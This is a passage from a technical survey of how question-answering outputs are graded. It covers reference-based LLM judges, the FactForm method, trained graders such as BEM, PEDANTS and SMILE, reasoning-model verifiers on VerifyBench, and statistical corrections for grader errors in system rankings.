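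These questions are an extreme case because almost nobody could answer them from memory. With the reference, grading mostly means comparing numbers, which explains the near-perfect kappa.

A reference can make grading worse when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. A judge that saw only the summary had a balanced error of 43.5%, compared with 44.8% when it also saw a correct reference summary. Giving the judge the original article improved its precision, but adding the reference alongside the article removed 82% of that gain. References did help on questions with a single answer.

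### Regrading EVOUNA by the facts

Short factual questions fall between these cases. They usually have one answer, but the references can be stale, too narrow or incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measures how much this matters in EVOUNA, whose labels record agreement with the references.

They drew 998 answers, one per question, in nearly equal numbers from each combination of dataset, answering system and original label. They labelled 400 of these for factual correctness: all 167 on which their own grader disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges, and 233 chosen at random from the rest. They weighted the results to correct for this uneven selection. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.74, and a third person settled the disputes. Of the 400 answers, 272 were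 correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 were refusals or could not be decided.

In the balanced sample, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. These shares don't describe EVOUNA as a whole, but they show that a mismatch with the references is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it is right.

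The table compares eight existing graders with FactForm, which the researchers developed. BEM and PEDANTS are small trained graders, while the LLM judges and FactForm use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Because some graders give scores between 0 and 1, strict error is the average amount by which correct answers fall short of 1, and lenient error is the average score of wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

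| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% | 41.6% | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% | 36.8% | 0.806 |
| Containment | 28.4% | 5.8% | 17.1% | 0.829 |
| BEM | 15.3% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 16.4% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 0.850 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% | 11.6% | 0.930 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 16.9% | 6.2% | 11.6% | 0.921 |
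| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 19.8% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 0.985 |

The references probably cause most of the LLM judges' strict errors, which look high for modern models. By the weighted counts, a grader that exactly reproduced EVOUNA's own human labels would have a strict error of about 22% and a lenient error of about 6%, for a balanced error of about 14%. All three LLM judges did better than that, so they must have disagreed with the original labels on some answers and usually been right.

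The researchers report results by dataset and by original label but not by answering system, so their results don't show whether a newer judge still grades Bing Chat's long answers worse than FiD's short ones. On Natural Questions, the LLM judges had a balanced error of 14.8% to 15.9%, compared with 11.1% for FactForm. On TriviaQA, which has long alias lists, they had 6.5% to 6.8%, compared with 4.4% for FactForm.

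### How FactForm works

FactForm accepts an answer that matches the references and looks for other evidence only if there is no match. It first prepares a factual note from the question alone. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches, a program collects about 4,000 characters of relevant text, and the model summarises the facts that answer the question. Because the note is written without the candidate answer, that answer can't influence which evidence the grader finds, and the same note can be used for every answer to the question. In the test, 786 of 998 notes contained the needed facts.

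The judge then receives the question, references, note and candidate answer, and fills in a form with up to five fields:

1. Does the answer commit to one answer, offer several or give none?
2. Is it equivalent to a reference, more specific, less specific, only part of what the question asks for, or different?
3. Does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open?
4. If the answer is different and the note is silent, does the judge itself believe the answer is correct?
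5. Does the answer contain a false statement about the very thing the question asks?

Under the first field's rule, a response that expresses doubt and then names one answer still counts as a commitment. Many judge prompts lack this rule. A program turns the choices into a score. The table shows how often each sequence of choices occurred and how often people judged those responses correct.

| Path | Score | Share of answers | Correct according to people |
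|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, note supports it | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts it | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
| Less specific, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Partial, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, note silent, judge believes it | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
| Different, note silent, judge unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, note silent, judge disbelieves it | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |
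| Several answers offered | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
| No answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |

A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability, *h*, that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. If *B* is the score from the form, the final score is:

s = 0.9B + 0.1h

For example, a less specific answer with a silent note and *h* = 0.8 scores 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.845. The probability mainly separates answers that take the same path. Without it, balanced error stays at 7.7%, but AUROC falls from 0.985 to 0.949.

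The answer "Columbus" shows the benefit. FactForm gives it full marks because the note supports it, even though it differs from every reference, while the correct-or-incorrect judge gives it 0. FactForm treats "Melbourne" similarly when the references name Moonee Ponds, the Melbourne suburb that Dame Edna Everage comes from.

Both the note and the form reduce error. FactForm's balanced error rises to 8.7% without the note and to 9.2% without the form. Giving the note to the three ordinary judges lowers their balanced error to between 9.5% and 9.7%. Even without retrieved facts, FactForm does better than the ordinary judges, perhaps because it lets the judge use its own knowledge only after the references fail to settle whether an answer is correct.

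### Limits of FactForm

If the references are complete and current, a plain comparison with them is at least as good as FactForm. On the pilot part of the development data, a correct-or-incorrect judge had a balanced error of 4.6% and FactForm had 6.9%. On the test answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the judge had 19.2% and FactForm 24.4%. Both errors are high because half of balanced error depends on the few factually wrong answers in that group, which both graders often accept. FactForm did better on the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, with 15.6% compared with 31.6% to 34.6% for the LLM judges.

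The note can also mislead the judge. For a question about which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength means a gale, the reference is 8, but the note listed both 8 and 9 as gales, so FactForm accepted "9". In another case, FactForm interpreted an answer too literally and rejected "New Zealand Cricket" for the national team nicknamed the Black Caps.

Results also depend on the model that fills in the form. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's scores changed by 0.033 on average, compared with about 0.02 for the two ordinary judges that give graded scores. 4.4% of the answers caused 93% of the difference, because one changed field can move a score from 0 to 1. On the 285 labelled answers that Terra scored under every prompt, FactForm's balanced error was 7.1%, against 5.0% to 5.1% for the ordinary judges. The intervals for those differences include zero, and Terra had declined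 to judge many of the harder answers under the ordinary prompts. FactForm's clear advantage in balanced error has therefore been shown with only one judge model. FactForm also costs about four times as much, at $0.0034 per answer for two runs.

### How grading errors shift a comparison

The same researchers built FactForm after noticing that incomplete references can reverse the choice between two ways of estimating confidence. A system can state the probability that its answer is correct, and a confidence rule either uses that probability unchanged or adjusts it using past results. Researchers usually compare rules by their Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the probability and the label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

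Suppose rules *a* and *b* give an answer the probabilities *p_a* and *p_b*, a grader gives it the score *s*, and the human label is *Y*. Under the grader's score, the difference between the two rules' squared errors is:

(p_a − s)² − (p_b − s)² = p_a² − p_b² − 2s(p_a − p_b)

The human label gives the same expression with *Y* in place of *s*. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the last term. With Δ for the difference between the rules over all answers, and *w_i* for the weight of answer *i*, the identity is:

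Δ_s − Δ_Y = −2 Σ w_i (p_ai − p_bi)(s_i − Y_i)

A grading error affects the comparison in proportion to how far the two rules disagree about that answer, so it has no effect if they give the same probability. If a grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the error favours whichever rule gave that answer the lower probability.

In one case from the pilot study, an adjusted rule gave a correct answer 0.72, while the raw probability was 1.00. Exact match rejected the answer, so the term is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the adjusted rule. Random errors can cancel out across many answers, but the exact-match errors did not, because exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers in the pilot and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The adjusted rules looked better than the raw probabilities by 0.239 under exact-match labels, but were worse by 0.103 under human labels.

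The reversal was weaker on new questions, where the adjusted rule was worse by only 0.017 under human labels, with an interval that includes zero. The identity is exact and applies to any grader. Averaging several runs of an LLM judge reduces its random errors but not its systematic ones, which include low scores for correct answers that the references omit.

### Whether a judge should obey a wrong reference

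Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference even when it is false. The correct answer to a question can change over time or differ between regions, and some datasets deliberately use counterfactual answers. The benchmark's creators decide what counts as correct. If a judge grades against its own answer instead, the standard is no longer fixed and the scores change with the choice of judge.

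The opposing argument is that a score should measure whether a system gives users correct answers. A user who asks for Ohio's largest city needs "Columbus", and a benchmark that penalises this answer because its reference is out of date favours systems with outdated knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* adds that a judge restricted to the references can't credit correct answers missing from them.

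Whether a judge should overrule the reference depends largely on which of the two is more likely to be wrong. On EVOUNA's trivia, the judge's own belief was right about nine times in ten when the references and the note did not settle the matter. On the finance and solar cell questions, judges without a reference made far more errors than judges with one. Overruling the reference is therefore easiest to defend on easy questions about well-known facts and riskiest on hard questions, where a judge has little basis for disagreement.

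The EVOUNA figures also support treating the two kinds of conflict differently. An answer that matches a reference is almost always correct, so checking it gains little, while one that doesn't match is correct often enough to be worth checking. FactForm follows this policy, so it still grades some answers by wrong references. It would classify "Cleveland" as a match and score it highly unless the judge flagged the answer as a false statement in the last field.

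Another solution is to grade as if the reference were correct but report any errors in it, as Krumdick and colleagues required of their human annotators. An LLM judge could do the same. The benchmark's maintainers could then correct the reference, as Zhang did for *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, and regrade every system. This treats all systems alike, whereas a judge that overrules references case by case helps only the answers it recognises as true.

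## Trained graders outside their training data

Running a large general model on every answer can be slow and expensive, so researchers have built smaller graders that only compare two answers. Most learn from answers that people or other models have already judged. They often do well on similar answers but worse on answers in another style.

### Similarity scores and their thresholds

The simplest of these graders measure how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

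*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) compares three designs. BERTScore gives each word its own embedding and matches it with the closest word in the other answer. A bi-encoder makes one embedding per answer, so researchers can store and reuse the reference embeddings. A cross-encoder processes both answers together and returns a score directly. The paper's cross-encoder, SAS, was trained on general sentence pairs with similarity ratings, not on graded answers. None of the three designs takes the question as input.

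The table shows how well the scores correlated with human labels, depending on whether the two answers had any words in common.

| Grader | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some | Natural Questions, no shared words | Natural Questions, some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

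The SQuAD pairs are two people's answers to the same question. The Natural Questions pairs contain a reference answer and a system's answer, which may be wrong. All three similarity scores were less reliable on the Natural Questions pairs. Wrong answers are often similar in kind to the right one, and Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found in *PEDANTS* that embedding methods give high scores to pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right".

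A similarity score also needs a threshold before it can mark an answer correct or incorrect. In *SMILE*, Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned several scores into verdicts on nine datasets and compared them with GPT-4o's verdicts. On questions about scanned documents, GPT-4o accepted 19% of the answers, BERTScore more than 99%, and sBERT, a bi-encoder, 5%. On three sets of video questions, sBERT accepted none. Yet BERTScore's raw scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human labels on 25 document answers, so useful information was lost when the scores were turned into verdicts.

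Tuning the threshold helps only if the scores separate good answers from bad ones. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) first used a threshold of 0.5, then chose the best threshold on training data. Tuning raised token F1's agreement with people from 76.0% to 82.9%, but BERTScore's only from 70.3% to 70.9%.

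### BEM

Bulian and colleagues then trained a grader on human verdicts. They call a candidate equivalent to a reference if it gives at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. This relation is asymmetric. For a question about an acquired condition that weakens the immune system, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was "HIV/AIDS". If the longer answer were the reference, a candidate that left out part of it could fail.

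BEM (short for BERT matching) is a small language model that reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and estimates whether the two answers are equivalent. Its training answers came from five models answering parts of SQuAD that those models had not trained on. Raters judged the 9,090 answers that did not match the reference exactly. On answers from three other systems, BEM agreed with people 89.7% of the time.

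BEM also depends less than F1 on the number of reference answers. For the strongest of the three systems, using one reference per question instead of all of them (three on average) lowered the F1 score from 95.0% to 87.3% and the BEM score from 97.0% to 93.0%. Human raters gave that system 96.8%.

All of BEM's training answers are short spans copied from a passage. Bulian and colleagues tested it on 300 answers to Natural Questions, excluding exact matches, and agreed with 87% of its verdicts. This tested BEM on new questions but not on a new answer style, because the system that answered them also copied from passages.

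Answers written by a language model are a harder test. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted added details such as a middle name or a more precise date, although a model may have invented them. The extra words in its training data always came from the passage, so BEM had little chance to learn to reject added details. This may partly explain why it graded the EVOUNA answers leniently. Bulian and colleagues also warn that BEM does not apply directly to long answers.

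### PEDANTS

PEDANTS is 5 megabytes, much smaller than BEM. Li and colleagues adapted seven rules from quiz competitions, including the television show *Jeopardy!*. One rule accepts well-known aliases, and another requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation.

The grader first predicts the type of question (such as "who" or "when") and the rule that applies. A final classifier then combines these predictions, the words in the question and answers, and their token overlap. All the classifiers use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

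The first step helps because two answers can have the same token F1 when only one of them is correct. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden" and is correct under the alias rule, while "2021" has the same F1 against "Jan 20, 2021" but is incorrect under the rule on dates.

PEDANTS was trained on BEM's 9,090 training pairs, to which GPT-4 added question types and rules, and on further examples that GPT-4 wrote and judged. Li and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, with answers from language models and *Jeopardy!* contestants. It agreed with human graders more often than a version of BEM did on short factual answers, and less often on datasets with longer answers. GPT-4 was the best grader overall. Many of the human graders used the same seven rules as PEDANTS, which probably gave PEDANTS some advantage.

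The main weakness of PEDANTS is its limited vocabulary. If the training data did not contain a word such as "chilly", PEDANTS cannot match it to "cold" and falls back on word overlap.

On some questions, every grader in the study was wrong, including GPT-4. One *Jeopardy!* clue asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had described in a 19th-century encyclopedia entry. The reference answer was Moscow, and the contestant said Saint Petersburg, which was Russia's capital for most of Kropotkin's life. The show's panel eventually accepted the contestant's answer. Better word matching could not have fixed this error, because the question had two acceptable answers and only one reference.

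### SMILE

SMILE needs no graded answers for training. A small language model rewrites each reference as a sentence, because candidates from modern systems are usually longer than references. For a question about the conversion rate of an event, the reference "8" becomes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". An off-the-shelf embedding model then measures how similar this sentence is to the candidate.

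The second part of the score checks keywords. It averages a containment check, worth 0 or 1, with the similarity between the reference and the closest phrase in the candidate. The default setting combines the two parts as:

SMILE = 0.3 × sentence similarity + 0.7 × keyword score

Every similarity lies between 0 and 1. If a candidate contains the reference as whole words, its keyword score is 1 and its total is at least 0.70. If it does not, the keyword score is at most 0.5 and the total at most 0.65. By this formula, the wrong answer "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" outranks any correct answer that words Hopper's name differently from the reference. (The paper prints an extra factor of ½, which would not change the order.)

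The published results do not fit the formula exactly. SMILE accepted slightly fewer answers than containment on one video dataset and many more on another. A single threshold could not produce both results, so the software may work differently from the formula.

Kendre and colleagues labelled 225 answers themselves, 25 from each dataset. With the original references, SMILE had an average correlation of 0.76 with these labels, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for containment. When every grader received the rewritten references, SMILE and GPT-4o were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.78. SMILE's correlation was higher on text questions (0.90) than on video questions (0.65), but results from samples of 25 can vary a lot by chance.

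A larger test used EVOUNA answers from two GPT models. SMILE had a correlation of 0.816 with the human labels, and GPT-4o had 0.821 when prompted to extract a short answer first. On GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions, SMILE reached 0.83. Containment would reach about 0.73 on the same kind of answers, judging from Wang and colleagues' figures, so SMILE's similarity parts seem to help.

All of these datasets have short factual references. A long reference would have no obvious keyword for SMILE to look for, and Kendre and colleagues do not claim that SMILE works on questions that need complex reasoning.

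### Fine-tuned judges

A larger language model starts with more general knowledge, but fine-tuning can narrow how it uses that knowledge. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. These judges mostly rated the quality of responses or chose the better of two, so the results are only indirect evidence about grading against reference answers.

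Each judge did well on its own kind of test and often much worse on another's. Prometheus, trained to score single responses, had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels on its own test, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it chose between two responses in the test set of another judge, JudgeLM, it was right only 24.6% of the time. Scoring the two responses separately raised this to 54.2%, still far below GPT-4's 84.2%.

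Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. To check this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the judges' size, on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with JudgeLM's 82.4%. Its verdicts were much closer to those of a larger model trained on the same data than to GPT-4's. The judges had also become worse at following new instructions. When the researchers asked two of them to reason before giving a verdict, both still answered in their old format.

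Style caused further errors. On pairs where the wrong response was more fluent or more detailed, the fine-tuned judges chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 was correct 64% to 77% of the time.

A judge trained on long answers can also fail on very short ones. Li and colleagues found that Prometheus 2, whose training data had long references, often rejected "No." where the reference was "No". It also rejected "four" as the number of albums a band had recorded, because the reference was "four albums".

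### Newer responses and unseen questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong response from the same model, and the judge had no reference answer. To score on a pair, it had to pick the right response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

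The table covers difficult mathematics problems and one of the three training methods, in which a judge learns to prefer good verdicts over bad ones. Every column except the last uses questions that were not in the training data.

| Base model | No training, newer responses | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Same, with questions from training |
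|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 64.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 79.1% |

The judges trained on older responses lost 1.6 to 5.5 points on newer ones. The same base models without training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer responses may be harder to judge. Singh and colleagues instead treat the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalise.

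Retraining gives clearer evidence because both judges are tested on the same newer responses. Training on newer responses instead of older ones raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.0 points in the table, and by 0.3 to 7.6 points across all three methods. Gains were smaller on a set of general knowledge questions, at 1.3 to 4.4 points. Even the judges trained on older responses did much better than the untrained models.

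The retrained judges also remained useful for older responses, scoring between 2.3 points below and 0.7 points above the judges trained on those responses. Updating an existing judge was less effective than training a new one. In the paper's table, updating raised accuracy on newer responses by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 points for Mistral 24B, and barely changed it for Ministral. The benefit described in the paper's text is larger.

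The strongest judge, Mistral 24B, had a larger drop on unseen questions. It scored 79.1% on new responses to questions from its training data, but 69.7% on questions it had not seen. The untrained version showed no such gap, so the difference came from training. Testing a trained judge on familiar questions could therefore overestimate how well it will grade a new benchmark. Giving the judge a reference answer might narrow the gap, but the study did not test this.

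### Verifiers for reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models grade huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, where each grade serves as a reward. A rule-based program can compare simple numbers but is unreliable on free text and unusual notation. Verifiers such as xVerify and CompassVerifier, both released in 2025, are language models fine-tuned to decide whether a response matches a reference answer.

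Judging equivalence can be difficult even for two short expressions. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These are equivalent if the question specifies 3.14 for π, but 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the question requires an exact value. A grader given only the two answers cannot tell which case applies, and a strict equality rule would get one case wrong.

The same problem affects ordinary questions. When Bulian and colleagues removed the question from BEM's input, BEM's accuracy on one system's answers fell from 90.7% to 89.3%. The question made little difference on average, but it can change the grade of an individual answer.

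### VerifyBench by answer type

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2025 are called *VerifyBench*. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) has 1,000 reasoning questions, divided equally among those with numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and text as answers. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing scores 50%. At least two people labelled every response.

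A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five LLM judges had split three to two. Only 291 of these responses are correct.

| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 79.6% | 74.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| xVerify 8B | 93.8% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 83.1% |
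| CompassVerifier 32B | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 87.9% |

On the ordinary set, the best general judges beat xVerify and CompassVerifier on every answer type. A third verifier, from Tencent, scored 95.4% on expressions, slightly better than any general judge. The verifiers look much stronger on the hard set, but that comparison needs care because a grader that rejected every answer would score 70.9% there, close to GPT-4o's result.

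The selection method also put some judges at a disadvantage. Because the five selecting judges split three to two on every response, their average accuracy could not exceed 60% when the researchers chose the set. Qwen3-32B was one of them. GPT-OSS-120B was not, and it tied with the best verifier. (The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score on the hard set, but its table shows 87.9%.)

The general judges made more mistakes when an answer had several parts. GPT-4o correctly graded 87.1% of answers with multiple numerical values, compared with 94.8% of all numerical answers. Judges often rejected correct values listed in a different order from the reference. They also rejected equations that were equivalent to the reference but not simplified. GPT-4o's accuracy on equations was 78.1%.

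Removing the reference lowered accuracy by roughly 5 to 18 points for most of the general judges tested. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.3% to 75.0%. The accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did not change, but it was already below 50%.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small model with different graders supplying the reward. Graders that had done well on VerifyBench led to larger gains in mathematics, and weak graders sometimes made the model worse.

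### VerifyBench in the sciences

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,989 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology for a separate benchmark also called *VerifyBench*. All the responses came from one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and averaged 4,553 tokens. They often include abandoned attempts and corrections, so a grader that reads the whole response has to find the model's final answer. Human annotators marked a response wrong if its reasoning reached the right result but its final answer did not state it.

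The researchers gave the grader either the full response or only the final answer, which the model being graded had placed in a marked box. They also set either a short or a long limit on the grader's output. They report that verdicts were highly sensitive to the form of the input. They also found that specialised verifiers were generally more accurate than general judges, accepting fewer wrong answers but rejecting more correct ones.

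xVerify 8B also did worse in mathematics than in chemistry. For full responses, the paper reports two unlabelled percentages per grader, probably accuracy and recall. xVerify 8B has 96.4% and 96.5% in chemistry, but 81.6% and 55.8% in mathematics. If the second figure is recall, it rejected about 44% of the correct mathematics responses. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general model of similar size, has 78.2% and 92.0% in mathematics. On the same reading, it recognised far more of the correct responses but accepted enough wrong ones to be slightly less accurate overall.

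The output limit can matter more than a model's ability to judge. With a limit of eight tokens, the Qwen3 models and several other graders gave no valid verdict on full responses. Many of these models normally write out their reasoning first, so they probably reached the limit before giving a verdict. A benchmark that uses one output limit for every grader may therefore measure whether a model can give a verdict within that limit.

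### Cost and repeatability against generality

Li and colleagues' PEDANTS study measured the cost of grading 10,000 answers. The GPT-4 figures depend on OpenAI's service at the time, while the other graders ran on the researchers' own hardware.

| Grader | Time | Storage | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 seconds | None | None |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | None |
| BERTScore | 5 minutes | 499 MB | None |
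| Prometheus 2 | 18.7 hours | 12 GB | None |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 hours | Unknown | $120 |

Prometheus 2, a specialised grader, took eight times as long as GPT-4 and was less reliable on short answers.

General judges have also become much cheaper. Based on the costs in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 10,000 answers twice with an ordinary judge prompt costs about $9. For a benchmark of a few thousand questions, saving a few dollars is a weak reason to accept a less accurate grader. Cost matters more in training, where a model may generate millions of responses. Yan and colleagues point out that grading them with a language model can cost about as much as generating them.

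Researchers who save a copy of a small grader can repeat an old evaluation exactly. They can do the same with an open-weight general judge if they keep the model, prompt and settings fixed, so repeatability is a reason to choose a model they can store, but not necessarily a specialised one. Repeatability does not guarantee accuracy, because the answers being graded can change while the grader stays the same.

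Specialised training helps small models most when the general model is weak. On the ordinary questions in Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, the 3B versions of xVerify and CompassVerifier scored about 90%, while the general model Llama 3.2 3B scored 61%. But Qwen3-4B, a newer general model of nearly the same size, scored 92% without this training. The verifiers clearly led on the hard set, scoring 83% and 85% to Qwen3-4B's 72%. Some of that lead may be because two of the five judges used to select the hard responses were also Qwen3 models.

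Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of grader by keeping the half of JudgeLM's verdicts in which it was most confident and sending the rest to GPT-4. They measured confidence by how concentrated the judge's word probabilities were in its verdict, after subtracting the same measure for the model before fine-tuning. The combination had an average performance of 77.5% over four tests, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone, and it halved the GPT-4 fees. The method depends on the judge being less confident about unfamiliar answers, so it would not catch confident mistakes about a new answer style.

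## What grading errors do to rankings and other decisions

Researchers mostly use graders to choose between options, such as two systems or two ways of estimating confidence. Mistakes that mostly favor one option can reverse the choice, while a larger number spread evenly across the options can leave it unchanged.

### From error rates to a score

Let *p* be a system's true accuracy, *s* the grader's strict error and *l* its lenient error. The grader accepts a share 1 − *s* of the correct answers and a share *l* of the wrong ones, so the measured score *m* is:

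m = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)l

Suppose system A gives terse answers and is right 70% of the time, while system B gives verbose answers and is right 75% of the time. The judge rejects 5% of A's correct answers and 20% of B's, and accepts 3% of each system's wrong answers.

- A scores 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.03 = 67.4%.
- B scores 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 60.8%.

The more accurate system finishes almost 7 points behind. Adding questions doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong scores more precise. Real systems can differ in strict error by more than this, as they did with the EVOUNA judge that ranked Bing Chat last.

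If the error rates are the same for both systems, the order survives:

m_B − m_A = (1 − s − l)(p_B − p_A)

The factor 1 − *s* − *l* is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. As long as J is positive, error rates that are the same for two systems shrink the gap between their scores but never reverse it. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports that treating all systems alike is enough for a judge to identify their ranking when answers are only right or wrong, but not when there are three or more grades. For example, a judge might give full credit to every half-right answer. A system whose answers are all half right would then score 100% instead of the 50% it deserves, and beat a system with 60% fully right answers and 40% wrong ones.

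Scores are usually wrong even when the ranking is right. A judge's errors cancel only if the true accuracy equals *l*/(*s* + *l*), where *s* is the share of correct answers it marks wrong (strict error) and *l* is the share of wrong answers it marks correct (lenient error). In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a judge with a strict error of 10% and a lenient error of 30% overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above it.

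### Recovering the true accuracy

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect screening tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (m − l) / (1 − s − l)

For A, this is 0.644/0.92, or 70%. For B, it is 0.5775/0.77, or 75%.

The correction needs a separate strict error for each system. Using the average of 12.5% for both gives A 76.2% and B 68.3%, so the order is still wrong and the gap is wider than before. A shared correction can't change the order because it subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same factor.

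Researchers estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of answers. With 100 labelled correct answers, a strict error of 20% has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 points, and a 95% interval of about 12% to 28%. For a strict error of 5%, the interval is about 1% to 9%. These intervals don't overlap, so a sample of this size can show that the judge is stricter with B. Whether it can also show that B is the better system depends on how the researcher uses the labels.

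One alternative to the Rogan–Gladen estimator is PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the accuracy that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average score on all the answers and its average on the sample:

p = (human score on sample) + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on sample)

The weight λ falls as the judge gets worse, and at zero the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

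The table gives standard errors for the invented example. People label 143 of A's answers and 133 of B's, which yields about 100 correct answers from each. The judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

| Method | Standard error for A | Standard error for B | 95% interval around B's true 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | ±10.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 1.9 points | 4.0 points | ±8.7 points |
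| PPI++, separate samples | 1.7 points | 2.7 points | ±6.3 points |

None of the three methods can reliably establish a 5-point lead with this many labels. For B, the Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. The intervals treat the two samples as independent and could be narrower if people labelled both systems' answers to the same questions.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

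### When a shared correction makes things worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
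| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

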